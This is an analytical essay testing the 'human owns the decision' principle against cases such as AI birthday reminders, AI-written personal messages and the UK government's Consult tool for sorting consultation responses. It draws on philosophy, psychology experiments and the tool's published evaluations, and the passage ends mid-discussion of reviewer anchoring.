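# The "human owns the decision" principle as a test for acceptable automation

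## What the principle says and what a test of automation must do

Under the "human owns the decision" principle, automating a process is ethically acceptable if and only if a human owns the decisions in it. Many laws and codes of practice contain related rules about human control over machines. Regulation often prescribes a "human in the loop", a person placed somewhere between a machine's output and its effect, according to *Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility*, a project summary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* for officials calls for meaningful human control "at the right stages". It is hard to specify which stages are the right ones and what the person has to do at them.

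Under the principle, automation is acceptable if and only if a human owns the decisions. It covers only whether handing work to a machine has made things worse by taking decisions away from people, not whether the decisions are good. A landlord who evicts a family out of spite owns that decision completely, but the principle gives no reason to approve of it.

### Blaker's argument

The principle's wording comes from Ben Blaker (2026), who works on AI projects in government and has to follow legal guidance that decision-making must not pass to AI. *Does the human still make the decision?* opens with an AI assistant that remembers a friend's birthday for its user. Most people feel that something has gone wrong in this case, and Blaker proposes the principle as a possible "north star" that would explain the feeling.

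He then narrows it. People already leave much of what comes before a choice to software, including reminders and pre-written messages, and few mind. Perhaps only the last step counts, so the question is whether the human makes the *final* decision.

The problem, according to Blaker, is that earlier steps limit what the final step can decide. A person chooses among the options she is given and judges them by the descriptions that come with them. His main example is the use of AI to label the themes in replies to a public consultation, where the labels affect which policies look reasonable afterwards. He makes an exception for steps with a single correct result, such as putting report X into email Y whenever it arrives. A human could not properly have done anything different, so automating the step takes nothing away. But many steps have more than one correct result, and choosing among them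 requires judging what matters. Blaker calls these steps normative, or value-laden. Summarising is the standard example, since two summaries of the same text can both be accurate and lean in different directions.

The narrowed version fails because a human can make the final decision after a machine has settled much of what there was to decide. The more value judgments the machine makes, the less freedom the human has in that final decision.

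The claim about scope seems hard to deny, but Blaker's argument establishes only that the process as a whole loses human judgement, not that the person at the end decides any less. Suppose a minister read a civil servant's summary last year and reads a machine's this year. She has about as much left to choose as before, because the civil servant's summary also narrowed her options, but the process no longer includes the civil servant's judgement. Whether this counts against the automation depends on whether "a human" in the principle means the people in the process taken together or the one who signs. A defender could also answer that owning a decision never required having *all* the power over it. Blaker concludes that nobody can simply say humans still have all of it, which leaves open how much is enough.

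In a footnote, he argues that a different outcome does not by itself show that humans have lost agency, because human processes are noisy and different officials would have reached different conclusions anyway. He suggests that the distribution of outcomes is a better indicator, since lost human agency implies a changed distribution, though a changed distribution does not imply lost agency. The second claim is correct, but the first looks too strong. A machine could learn from past files to reproduce the officials' verdicts in the same proportions, quirks included. The distribution would then stay the same even though no official had decided anything. A changed distribution can therefore be a reason to suspect that officials are no longer deciding, but an unchanged one does not show that they still are.

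In another footnote, Blaker writes that the principle requires more than that some human be accountable. If accountability were enough, a person could satisfy the principle by announcing that he does not make the decisions but is happy to take the blame.

### Older relatives

That footnote puts Blaker at odds with the best-known precursor of his principle, a page said to come from an internal IBM training in 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", then "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), *A computer can never be held accountable*, collects the little that is known about its origin. The image seems to have first appeared on Twitter in February 2017. The user who posted it dated it to 1979 and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched for it several times without success, though branch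 offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. IBM's website nevertheless attributes the lines to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" at the head of Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, which concludes that there is no hard-and-fast line between decisions for machines and decisions for people.

Contributors to a thread on the forum Metabunk have also transcribed text from what appear to be companion pages. One page lists a computer's mandate: whatever authority its social environment grants it, a responsibility to perform as the programmer directed, and accountability "none whatsoever". One contributor thought the pages were more likely a genuine workshop handout than an elaborate hoax, and the evidence probably doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

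The page's reasoning has a gap, whatever the page's origin. Because a computer cannot be accountable, someone else must be, if anyone is, but it does not follow that this person must make the decision. The contributor who thought the page was probably a handout raises this objection, saying that whoever delegated authority to the tool is certainly accountable. The second line follows from the first only if the person who answers for a management decision must also make it. Blaker's remark about the happy blame-taker in effect endorses that premise. It appeals to the reader's sense that the blame-taker is cheating, which may well be sound but is not yet an argument.

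The other related principle is much better documented. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced technology, brought AI researchers and industry leaders together at Asilomar. The participants revised a draft list of principles in small groups and then voted on competing versions. At least 90% of them supported each of the 23 principles in the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Under principle 16 of the institute's *AI Principles*, headed "Human Control", humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the delegation should serve objectives that humans have chosen.

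The principle may attract such broad agreement because it rules out little. When Conn (2017) put it to several experts in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene replied that it was unclear what would violate it, since humans build AI systems and so in some sense delegate every decision those systems make. Greene then suggested a more substantive reading, that people should have consciously decided to let the machine make these particular decisions. The operator of a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but she has accepted that the robot will. On this reading, a firm would violate the principle if its software had gradually come to choose its suppliers without anyone having agreed to that.

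Greene also saw a difficulty with this reading. Someone who tells an assistant to solve a problem does not add that the assistant should not commit murder or spend all the company's money. A more flexible machine has more discretion, meaning that an instruction leaves more for it to decide, and the person's consent to the instruction covers less of what the machine does.

### What deciding is, and who may do it

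In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), published in the year the IBM page supposedly dates from, the philosopher James Moor drew two distinctions that help here. One is between a narrow and a broad sense of making a decision. In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select a course of action, regardless of what led up to it. Someone who picks a card during a card trick decides in this sense. In the broad sense, deciding includes finding the possible courses of action, evaluating them and selecting one on that basis, as a player does when choosing a move in checkers.

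Moor used the distinction to answer people who thought computers could decide only in the way a coin toss decides. His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board. By playing many games, it learned how much weight to give each feature, and it eventually beat a human champion. Moor considered this a clear case of deciding in the broad sense. He also rejected the reply that real deciding has to be conscious, since people choose clothes, food and manoeuvres in heavy traffic without noticing.

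In these terms, Blaker's narrowed version of the principle reserves the narrow decision for the human and lets the machine take any amount of the broad one. He objects that a narrow decision may matter very little once someone else has done the rest. A magician's volunteer, for example, picks the card, but the magician may have steered the choice.

Moor also distinguishes the *power* to make decisions, which requires the right position and authority, from the *ability* to make them, which is competence. Only one person at a time has the power to make US presidential decisions, although many may have the ability. Moor used this distinction against the objection that computers never decide because humans always use them to decide. Voters also use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. In his view, delegating decision-making power means delegating control, and people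 who describe the computer as a mere instrument tend to underestimate how much control they have given up.

The principle is hard to apply when a person or program has only one of the two, ability or power. A program that recommends a treatment may have only the ability. A clerk whose approval the rules require, but who cannot follow the analysis he is approving, has only the power, and it is not obvious that he owns the decision.

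### Making, authorising and answering for

"Owning" a decision can mean at least three things. A person may *make* the decision herself. She may *authorise* it by giving someone or something else the power to make it. Or she may *answer for* it, meaning she must justify it when others ask. In ordinary life one person often does all three, which is why one word has been enough.

Blaker means that a human makes the decision. Under the Asilomar principle, humans authorise delegation, and the machine may then decide. The IBM page's premise is about who answers for a decision, but its conclusion is about who makes it, which leaves a gap in its reasoning. Much of the apparent agreement that humans should stay in charge of decisions probably exists because some people take "in charge" to mean making them, while others take it to mean authorising or answering for them.

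Actual cases separate the three quite easily. The robot's operator authorises the footsteps without making them. The blame-taker answers for decisions he neither made nor looked at. Moor gives the opposite example, in which a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only found the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Humans made nearly the whole decision by choosing the size of the cut and the rule for distributing it, and the announcement helps them avoid answering for it.

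The three also differ in whether they can pass to a machine. A person can authorise a machine to take over making a decision. But Moor held that the computers he had in mind, which he assumed were not persons, were only causally responsible for their decisions, never legally or morally responsible. If he is right, the duty to answer for a decision either stays with a human or lapses. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised the second possibility with Conn, pointing out that without human control it may be unclear who is responsible.

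### The steps of a process

Moor's broad sense treats everything before the selection as one block, but engineers have divided it more finely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system may be highly automated in some functions and much less in others. Asking whether a process "is automated" is therefore too coarse.

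The steps of an ordinary office decision fit this model fairly well. In the example below, a council has a flat to allocate.

| Function | Everyday step | What a machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Remembering | Alert an officer that an application has been waiting for six weeks |
| Analysing information | Summarising and sorting | Reduce each file to a page and group similar cases |
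| Selecting an action | Scoring and recommending; final approval | Rank the applicants and put forward a name for the officer to approve |
| Carrying out the action | Acting | Send the offer, or withdraw it after a week without a reply |

Recommending and final approval share a row because they are the machine's and the human's parts of one function. The approval is a *sign-off*, a person's agreement to a machine's result before it takes effect. The last row also covers *advance instructions*, the rules or goals that a person sets and a machine then carries out without asking again. Remembering fits its row a little loosely, since the officer may once have known about the application and the reminder brings it back to mind when she can act on it.

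Parasuraman and colleagues built the model for designers, and they stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their main criterion for judging automation is how well people perform alongside it. We can use their functions to address an ethical question without adopting that criterion.

Dividing a decision into a clean sequence of steps is still a simplification. Samuel's program analysed a position by trying out selections, so analysis and selection ran together, and people do something similar when they read a file with a provisional answer already in mind. Officers also send files back for more information, which returns the work to an earlier step. Each step contains smaller versions of the others, since writing a summary involves finding the material, weighing it and selecting what to keep. The table also leaves out the earlier decision that need will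 count for more than time on the waiting list. Taking the steps one at a time is still useful because it shows what each contributes, as long as the sequence isn't taken as a full description of how an office works.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes models of this kind for a different reason. Sheridan and Verplank's influential 1978 scale ranked systems on ten levels from human control to computer autonomy, which implied that more automation must mean less human control. He thinks the four functions refined the scale without removing that implication. He argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that both can be high. For example, a surgical robot lets a surgeon make a more precise incision than her hand alone could. This limits Blaker's claim that automation uses up human freedom but doesn't refute it, because the robot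 helps to carry out a cut that the surgeon has chosen. Blaker was writing about machines that take over value-laden steps, and a surgeon whose robot also chose where to cut would be in a different position.

### Four demands on a test

To serve as a test of acceptable automation, the principle should meet four demands: it gives a verdict, it distinguishes cases that differ morally, outsiders can check it, and its verdict depends on what matters.

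*It gives a verdict.* Applying the test to a real process should produce an answer, and for some processes the answer should be no. Greene's difficulty with the Asilomar principle is that nothing could fail it on a loose reading. The verdict could also be a ranking, which would help someone choose between two arrangements. Bonderud may be right that the line is a moving target that depends on risk and reward, but that conclusion gives a manager nothing to apply.

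*It separates cases that differ morally.* It should also treat alike the cases that do not. A requirement that some named person be accountable treats an official who has studied the file the same as one who has only signed his name, which is the failing Blaker pointed to. A test would make the opposite error if it accepted a birthday reminder but rejected the same reminder with the words "you should message her" added, when the added words don't change what the reader does.

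*Outsiders can check it.* The people with most reason to ask whether a human made a decision, such as a rejected applicant, an auditor or a court, usually weren't present when it was made. Moor thought that whenever somebody invokes a computer's decision, it is fair to ask what competence the computer is supposed to have and how anyone has demonstrated it. Either question would have exposed the layoff announcement. He also noted that the evidence needed depends on the decision. Where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of results is enough. Where they are fuzzy, as in grading essays, there may be no agreed list of correct answers, so one has to look at the justifications. Standards for value-laden steps are fuzzy almost by definition, so an outsider needs to see reasons to know whether a human took such a step. Shneiderman recommends audit trails and independent oversight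 bodies, which help in part, but a log can show that an officer opened a file and clicked "approve" without showing whether she formed a view.

*It tracks what matters.* People care about human decisions for some further reason, whether that is the quality of the result, the standing of the person affected or the freedom of the one who decides. A test is good only if the systems that pass it tend to serve that reason. An airbag has to open faster than any driver could approve it. If the principle required a human to make that decision, it would rule out a device that almost nobody objects to, so either the "only if" half is too strong or "owns" must sometimes mean only "authorised beforehand". A human's presence is also poor evidence that a system is acceptable. John Havens, who directed an engineering-ethics initiative at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, told Conn that the most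 dangerous arrangement is one in which people hear that the system works 99% of the time and need only sit there, because they stop paying attention.

The last two demands are hard to meet together. An outsider can most easily verify a name, a timestamp or a click, but an organisation can supply all of these without anyone having thought about the case. Most people hope for that thought when a human decides, and it leaves much less evidence.

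## Remembering: reminders, prompts and ready-written messages

Remembering seems like the easiest step to automate. A date has one correct value, and a device that brings it up at the right moment doesn't decide what to do about it. Blaker's birthday case is useful because it starts with a reminder and gradually gives the device more to do, until the device also suggests that the person do something and writes the message.

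### Five ways to wish Ann a happy birthday

In Blaker's example, a friend, Ann, tells the user that her birthday is two weeks away. In the simplest version, the user remembers it. In the second, he puts the date in his calendar, which reminds him on the day. In the third, he has altered his calendar to add an instruction to every notification, so the reminder reads "Today is Ann's birthday. You should message her." In the fourth, he gives the date to an AI agent, which tells him two weeks later that it is Ann's birthday and that he should wish her well. In the last, a platform such as LinkedIn notifies him of the birthday and supplies a finished greeting.

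| Version | What the person settles | What the device settles |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided memory | Whether to write, when, and what to say | Nothing |
| Calendar date | Which dates to keep, whether to write, what to say | When the date comes back to mind |
| Calendar with "you should message her" | The same, plus a standing rule that birthdays call for a message | When the date and the rule come back to mind |
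| Agent that gives the same advice | Which dates to pass on, whether to follow the advice, what to say | When to bring the date up, and that it calls for a message |
| Ready-written message | Whether to send it and whether to change it | Which occasions to bring up, when, and a first wording |

Ann is delighted with the message until she asks how he remembered. He says his AI agent told him to send it, and she calls him a psychopath. Blaker suspects she would have reacted better to "my agent reminded me", although it describes the same event.

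He also finds that the altered calendar feels almost as wrong as the agent, even though the user wrote the extra line himself. He concludes that the user, or at least the user's past self, was in charge all along. That seems right. The notification probably feels wrong because it is phrased as an instruction, which sounds as if somebody has issued it. With the calendar, that somebody is the user, but with the agent it may not be. Who made the decision depends on how the notification came about, even if the text on the screen is the same.

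### Facts, intentions and suggestions

A device that helps someone remember may store a fact, store an intention, or suggest a new intention. "Ann's birthday is on the 14th" is a fact. "Message Ann on the 14th" records an intention if the user has decided to do it. If an agent has only the date and comes up with the message itself, it has added a suggestion, which becomes an intention only when the user accepts it.

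The philosopher Michael Bratman explained why a stored intention can count as a decision already made. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as parts of plans. Intending to do something means having settled on it, which is more than wanting it very much. Someone who has settled on a course of action stops weighing it up and needs a reason to reconsider. She works out how to do it and avoids conflicting plans. People need such intentions because they have little time to think when they act, and because others and their own later selves must be able to rely on what they will do. Plans are usually partial. A woman may decide to visit her sister in June and leave the choice of train for later.

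On this account, a user who resolved two weeks ago to message Ann made the decision then. When the notification arrives, he carries it out, and the act is his even if he doesn't decide again, just as a passenger can get off at her stop without deciding again where she is going. This counts against any reading of the principle that requires a human decision at the last moment.

The altered calendar is a slightly odder case than this, because the user added the instruction to all of his notifications. He adopted a general policy and never decided anything about Ann in particular. The policy works well enough for Ann's birthday, but it would work badly for the birthday of someone he had since fallen out with. He can still revise it, and reading the notification gives him a chance to notice that it no longer fits.

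The agent is harder to classify. If he told it Ann's birthday, he probably already meant to wish her well, since people seldom write down a birthday out of interest in the date. In that case the agent only restated his plan. But if he let the agent read his messages and it picked out the birthday without his having thought about it, the plan began with the agent's advice. A fairly good way to tell these situations apart is to ask what he would have done if the agent had given him only the date. The advice made no difference if he would have written to Ann anyway. If he would have done nothing, the agent made the decision for him, unless he stopped to consider whether the advice was good.

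An agent with some discretion over what to mention can also leave things out. A calendar shows every date its owner entered, but an agent might skip a cousin he rarely writes to. He could turn down a suggestion he saw, but in this case he would never learn that there was anything to decide.

### Otto's notebook

Bratman's account is hard to apply to a calendar. It describes a mind that holds on to its plans, and a plan that its owner has completely forgotten can't guide what he does in the meantime. Perhaps the calendar keeps only a record of the intention, and the user forms a new one from it on the day.

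*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers a way to resist this. It compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries, and he looks the address up. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same part in his life as memory does in hers. The entry's location outside his skull shouldn't by itself disqualify it, since the dispute is about whether the mind ends at the skull.

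They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He endorses it automatically when he reads it.
- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They consider the first three crucial. They call the requirement of past endorsement arguable, because a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

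A birthday in a calendar meets these standards well if the user really relies on it. He then trusts the date as much as Otto trusts the address. If he mostly goes by memory and looks only now and then, the entry is a less clear case, as Clark and Chalmers say of a Filofax that its owner often ignores. The line "you should message her" does worse on automatic endorsement, since Blaker thinks people soon stop noticing such lines. Treating the line as a stored *intention* also extends the argument beyond its original subject. Clark and Chalmers argue for beliefs and mention desires only in passing, when they suggest that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. The philosopher Brie Gertler, in a critical discussion, regards even the claim about particular beliefs as more contentious than the claim that a device such as a calculator can be part of someone's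 thinking.

The agent stores the date as well as the calendar does. Its *advice* is readily available too, and Blaker's user follows it promptly, so he appears to endorse it automatically. But he has not endorsed it in the past, and owning a decision requires past endorsement, even if belief doesn't. Otherwise, the more blindly the user obeyed the agent, the better its advice would qualify as part of his own mind, and complete obedience would count as complete ownership. Clark and Chalmers leave open what Otto believes if somebody has tampered with his notebook. Whatever the answer, a stranger who wrote "visit the museum today" in it would have chosen Otto's outing for him, even if Otto took the entry for his own.

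A defender of the principle doesn't need the extended mind thesis to be true. Someone who finds it absurd to locate beliefs in a calendar can still accept that a man who follows his own note is carrying out his own decision. The defender can borrow from Otto's case the condition that the owner put the entry there on purpose, which is the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure of.

### What Ann minds

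Blaker's first explanation of Ann's reaction is that the AI took control of the decision to wish her well. But she had asked how he remembered, and people don't decide to remember. Perhaps the message pleased her because it seemed to show that he had been thinking of her, and she was dismayed to learn that it showed much less. If so, she misses his care, regardless of who made the decision.

The philosopher Angela Smith opens "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005) with a similar case, in which she forgot a close friend's birthday and was mortified. She hadn't chosen to forget, but she still thought she had something to apologise for, because what a person notices and remembers tends to reflect what she judges to be important. Neil Levy, a critic of this view, places Smith in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* among philosophers who think responsibility for something depends on whether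 it reflects where a person stands on questions of value. For them, a lack of control matters only when it breaks that connection. If Smith is right, Ann can fairly credit or blame a friend for remembering or forgetting, even though he decided to do neither. The principle covers only decisions, so it doesn't account for this loss.

Avishai Margalit ties memory to care even more closely, arguing in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002) that someone who forgets a person he once cared about has stopped caring. This is plausible for people but much less so for dates. Otto might forget Ann's birthday without caring about her any less, and as Blaker says, a good memory has little to do with how much one cares. A forgetful man who writes the date down as soon as he hears it also takes a precaution that an indifferent man wouldn't bother with. The care explanation therefore accounts for why most people accept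 the calendar, since making the entry is itself a sign of care.

Blaker observes in a footnote that putting friends' events in a calendar is "cute" but learning them with flashcards is not, and that a diary note about a friend's tastes is fine but a master document of such notes is not. The flashcards take more effort than the calendar and leave every decision with the user, so neither a lack of effort nor a lost decision explains the discomfort. Maybe flashcards make the friend seem like a subject to study for an exam. People's reactions to these cases depend partly on how friends usually treat each other, which changes over time, so they are an unreliable guide to who owns a decision.

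### Experiments on reminders and borrowed words

Psychological research bears on the two explanations. If the trouble were a lost decision, a reminder from another person should do little harm, since whoever receives it still decides whether to act. Wang, Chaudhry and Koch (2022) found in *Reminders Undermine Impressions of Genuine Gratitude* that such reminders do harm. In one experiment, participants read emails in which two colleagues in turn thanked a third for a favour. The second thanker seemed less genuine than the first. The difference was larger when the emails went to the whole group, so that the first acted as a reminder. Participants thought the second thanker was under social pressure. The 2024 journal version, which has the same title, reports the effect across ten studies, none of which involved a machine.

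The 2022 poster lists two conjectures directly relevant to Ann. One is that the effect extends to "happy birthday". The other is that reminders people set for themselves might have the opposite effect. If so, that would support treating the altered calendar differently from the agent.

Help with wording can also do harm when it comes from a person. Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) describes a study in which participants thought that a fictional friend who had used AI for a message had made less effort. The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships* reports that help from another human had the same negative effect on the relationship. This is awkward for the principle as worded, because humans own every decision when one person helps another to write, yet the friend is still disappointed.

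More recent experiments focus on AI. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants, covering tasks from computer code to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants judged people who used AI to write personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when those people were open about it and had good reasons. They were far less critical of using AI for practical tasks. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins gives the example of organising a schedule for Valentine's Day, which is about the closest these studies come to the case of a birthday saved in a calendar.

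*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) examines why the sender's reputation suffers. In the main experiment, 280 participants imagined that a friend called John had sent them a message of thanks, apology, bragging or blame. Half saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message. On a seven-point scale, the label lowered John's warmth rating from 5.59 to 4.76 for thanks and from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology, or roughly 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. It didn't lower his rating for bragging or blaming. If people simply disapproved of AI help, the label should have lowered his rating in all four cases. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a labelled message is weaker evidence about its sender's character, whether that evidence would otherwise be favourable or unfavourable.

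By itself, this result fits both explanations, because a message that John didn't decide to send would also reveal little about him. But the researchers asked participants who saw labelled messages why John had used AI, and coded the answers. Of the 145 tags, 73 were for help in finding the right words and only 9 were for a lack of regard for the other person. Many participants therefore seem to have assumed that John had decided to thank or apologise, and meant it, yet as a group they still rated him as less warm. This is some evidence against the lost-decision explanation, though it comes from imagined scenarios with about 35 people in each group.

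In practice, a friend will often not know that AI wrote a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) gave 647 American participants an email from someone called Alex, which for a quarter of them was a thank-you message from a close friend. Within each scenario, only the information about the email's origin varied. Participants told that Alex had generated all of it with AI and changed nothing rated Alex far lower, by 1.69 standard deviations, than those told that Alex had written every word. Participants told nothing about its origin rated Alex about as highly as if Alex had written it (d = 0.07, not a significant difference). Yet 46% of the sample had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Even when the researchers raised the possibility of AI, ratings fell only as far as they would if participants had put the chance that Alex had used it at about one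 in five. Two later experiments with more than 1,300 participants again found a penalty for known AI use, according to the University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*.

Most people would think it worse if the user hid the agent from Ann, which suggests that her reaction isn't the only thing wrong with it. Senders seem to feel something similar. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people felt guiltier when they imagined using AI to write birthday cards, thank-you messages and love letters than when they imagined writing these themselves. The guilt may come from passing off the AI's words as their own, which a user who writes his own message after a reminder doesn't do. None of these AI experiments tests a machine that prompts the sender to write his own message,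 so they are more relevant to LinkedIn's ready-written greeting than to Blaker's agent.

Interviews show a less uniform pattern. Most participants in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took another person's use of AI as a sign of real effort. One nearly cried on learning that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A smaller number thought it insincere, although all of them had used AI for such advice themselves. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) also found that some partners felt reassured when they learned about the AI and others felt betrayed. Their reaction depended mostly on whether they thought the sender had taken trouble or had handed off something he should have said himself. This favours the care explanation, since much the same use of AI can leave one person touched and another hurt. But the partners who felt betrayed were also objecting that finding the words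 was the sender's responsibility.

### Tasks that are one's own

In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) separates that complaint from worries about reliability. Even though a computer might choose better than a person does, some tasks would still be inappropriate for "anyone (or anything) other than oneself" to do. His examples are choosing a gift for a friend and solving the daily crossword. Nobody else is waiting for the crossword answers, so nobody can feel neglected if a machine fills them in, but the person still hasn't done the crossword. Kuflik thinks that outcomes matter but that it can also matter who brings them about, and that there is a limit to how much of a person's life others can live for her.

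His "anyone" includes other humans. A shop assistant who picks the gift takes over the task as much as a computer would. For tasks of this kind, the principle would have to require that a particular person own the decision, not just any human.

It is less clear which parts of a birthday greeting the sender should do himself. Choosing a gift is value-laden throughout, because it depends on what he knows about his friend and what he thinks would please her. Looking up her birthday is not, so a user who leaves the date to a calendar still has the whole task Kuflik has in mind. A user who leaves the wording to LinkedIn gives up part of that task, but how much depends on the message. Blaker remarks that the user would probably have written something similar to the platform's congratulations anyway. This is true when a distant colleague gets a new job, and the colleague wouldn't have learned much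 about the user from his own three words either. It would be true for Ann only if he had nothing in particular to say to her.

The technology philosopher Evan Selinger made a broader objection in "Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths" (2014), whose title comes close to Ann's diagnosis. One of his targets was BroApp, which sent affectionate texts to a man's girlfriend on a schedule. Selinger argued that automating affection removes the attention and effort that make it worth receiving, and that the app depended on the girlfriend not finding out. John Danaher replied in "Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants" (2018) that this doesn't justify a general objection to such help. He argued that people shouldn't hand over communication that is valuable because the sender attends to it at the time, but that a lot of everyday communication isn't like that, and an assistant may even help someone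 keep up relationships he would otherwise neglect.

Danaher's reply works well for reminders, because someone prompted to call his mother still has to make the call, and his attention goes into it. It works less well for BroApp, which sends messages without asking, and only partly for ready-written greetings, where the sender attends just long enough to press a button. Selinger's objection applies in both cases, even though the user may own the decision in the ordinary sense because he installed the app or pressed the button.

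So the "if" half of the principle fails for personal messages. A user can decide to write to Ann and to let a machine find the words, own both decisions, and still let her down. The "only if" half holds with a change. A device may remember for a person only if the judgement that the matter calls for action is that person's own, made either when she sets the reminder or when she reads it. The calendar passes, with or without its extra line. The agent also passes if the user already meant to write or stops to think about the advice, but it fails if he follows the advice without thinking. In an office, nobody takes a reminder as a sign of affection, and omissions become the more serious problem. If the software brings up an application that has waited six weeks, a housing officer can judge whether it calls for action, but she can't judge one that the software has left out.

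## Summarising and sorting: what the decision-maker gets to see

A summary leaves out nearly all of its source material even when it works, whereas a reminder system that leaves out an application has failed. Whoever writes the summary therefore has to choose what the reader will see. UK government departments have begun using software for part of this work in public consultations, and have published enough about it to show which choices the software makes.

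In a consultation, a department describes a policy it is considering and invites comments. Civil servants or contractors then read the comments, draw up a list of themes and count how many comments mention each. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult that uses large language models to do most of the sorting.

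### From responses to dashboard

DSIT's 2025 record of the tool describes a chain of prompts. The model labels each response as for or against the proposal and extracts topics from batches of responses. It then merges similar topics into a much shorter list and rewords them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

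The policy team then adds, edits or removes themes. Once the team has approved the list, the model assigns every response to whichever themes fit. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials look up the original comments.

| Step | Who does it | What there is to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting responses | Officials | Nothing, once they have chosen the questions |
| Proposing themes | The machine | Which points are separate and which belong together |
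| Revising themes | Officials | The same, and which themes matter for the policy |
| Assigning responses to themes | The machine, sometimes with human checks | How much to read into a comment |
| Presenting the results | The machine draws the dashboard, officials decide what to pass on | How many themes the minister sees, and in what order |

Every step after the first involves some value judgement. Someone who writes that the last bus leaves before her shift ends may be complaining about timetables, access to work, or both. An analyst has to decide how much to infer, and two careful analysts may decide differently.

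DSIT states that Consult "makes no decisions" and so has no appeals process. The tool makes no decisions in Moor's narrow sense, because it doesn't select a policy, but it does take part in the decision in his broad sense. It also merges topics before any official sees the list, so officials must notice a merger before they can undo it.

### How often reviewers changed the machine's answer

The evaluators measure agreement between the machine and a reviewer with an F1 score. *Recall* is the share of the reviewer's themes that the machine also assigned, and *precision* is the share of the machine's themes that the reviewer accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. If a reviewer thinks a response mentions cost and safety, and the machine assigned only cost, precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.67. The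 evaluators average the F1 scores of all the responses, so an F1 of 0.76 does not mean that the machine got 76% of the responses right.

Consult, the UK government's AI tool for sorting consultation responses into themes, had its first live trial on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) describes how officials refined the tool's themes for six questions and then checked how it had sorted more than 2,000 responses. According to the tool's web page, *Consult*, they made no changes for 60% of responses and took a median of 23 seconds over each. Their changes hardly affected the ranking of themes, which the same page calls "the key driver of policy recommendations". French, Ryall and colleagues, who evaluated the trial, describe the rankings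 with and without those changes as near-identical.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water sector in England and Wales, received over 50,000 responses. Two groups of experts checked a sample. Consult's answer matched that of at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either of two groups. *Insights*, the Incubator's own collection of findings, gives a fairer measure, with reviewers leaving Consult's suggestions unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses.

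If these numbers cover the same responses, both groups kept the machine's answer for about half of them (64 + 69 − 83 = 50). The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so they agreed on a different answer from the machine's for only about 5%. Either Consult rarely made a mistake that everybody could see, or the reviewers rarely moved far from the answer they were shown.

The largest evaluation covered a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI had 125 people review 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In one phase, two reviewers independently checked the same 1,000 responses per question. In the next, a single reviewer checked up to 5,000 per question. The single reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses, with a mean F1 of 0.816. Pairs of reviewers gave identical answers for 65%, with an F1 of 0.710. Replacing Consult's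 labels with the reviewers' corrections moved themes by half a rank on average. The Incubator concluded that reviewers agreed more closely with Consult's sorting than with each other's.

### Agreement with a draft

Every DWP reviewer, including those in the pairs, saw Consult's labels before giving an answer, which makes the comparison between people and machine hard to interpret. Suppose two editors correct copies of the same letter and each changes three words, with no overlap. Each corrected letter differs from the draft in three words and from the other letter in six, so both are closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft was rather poor.

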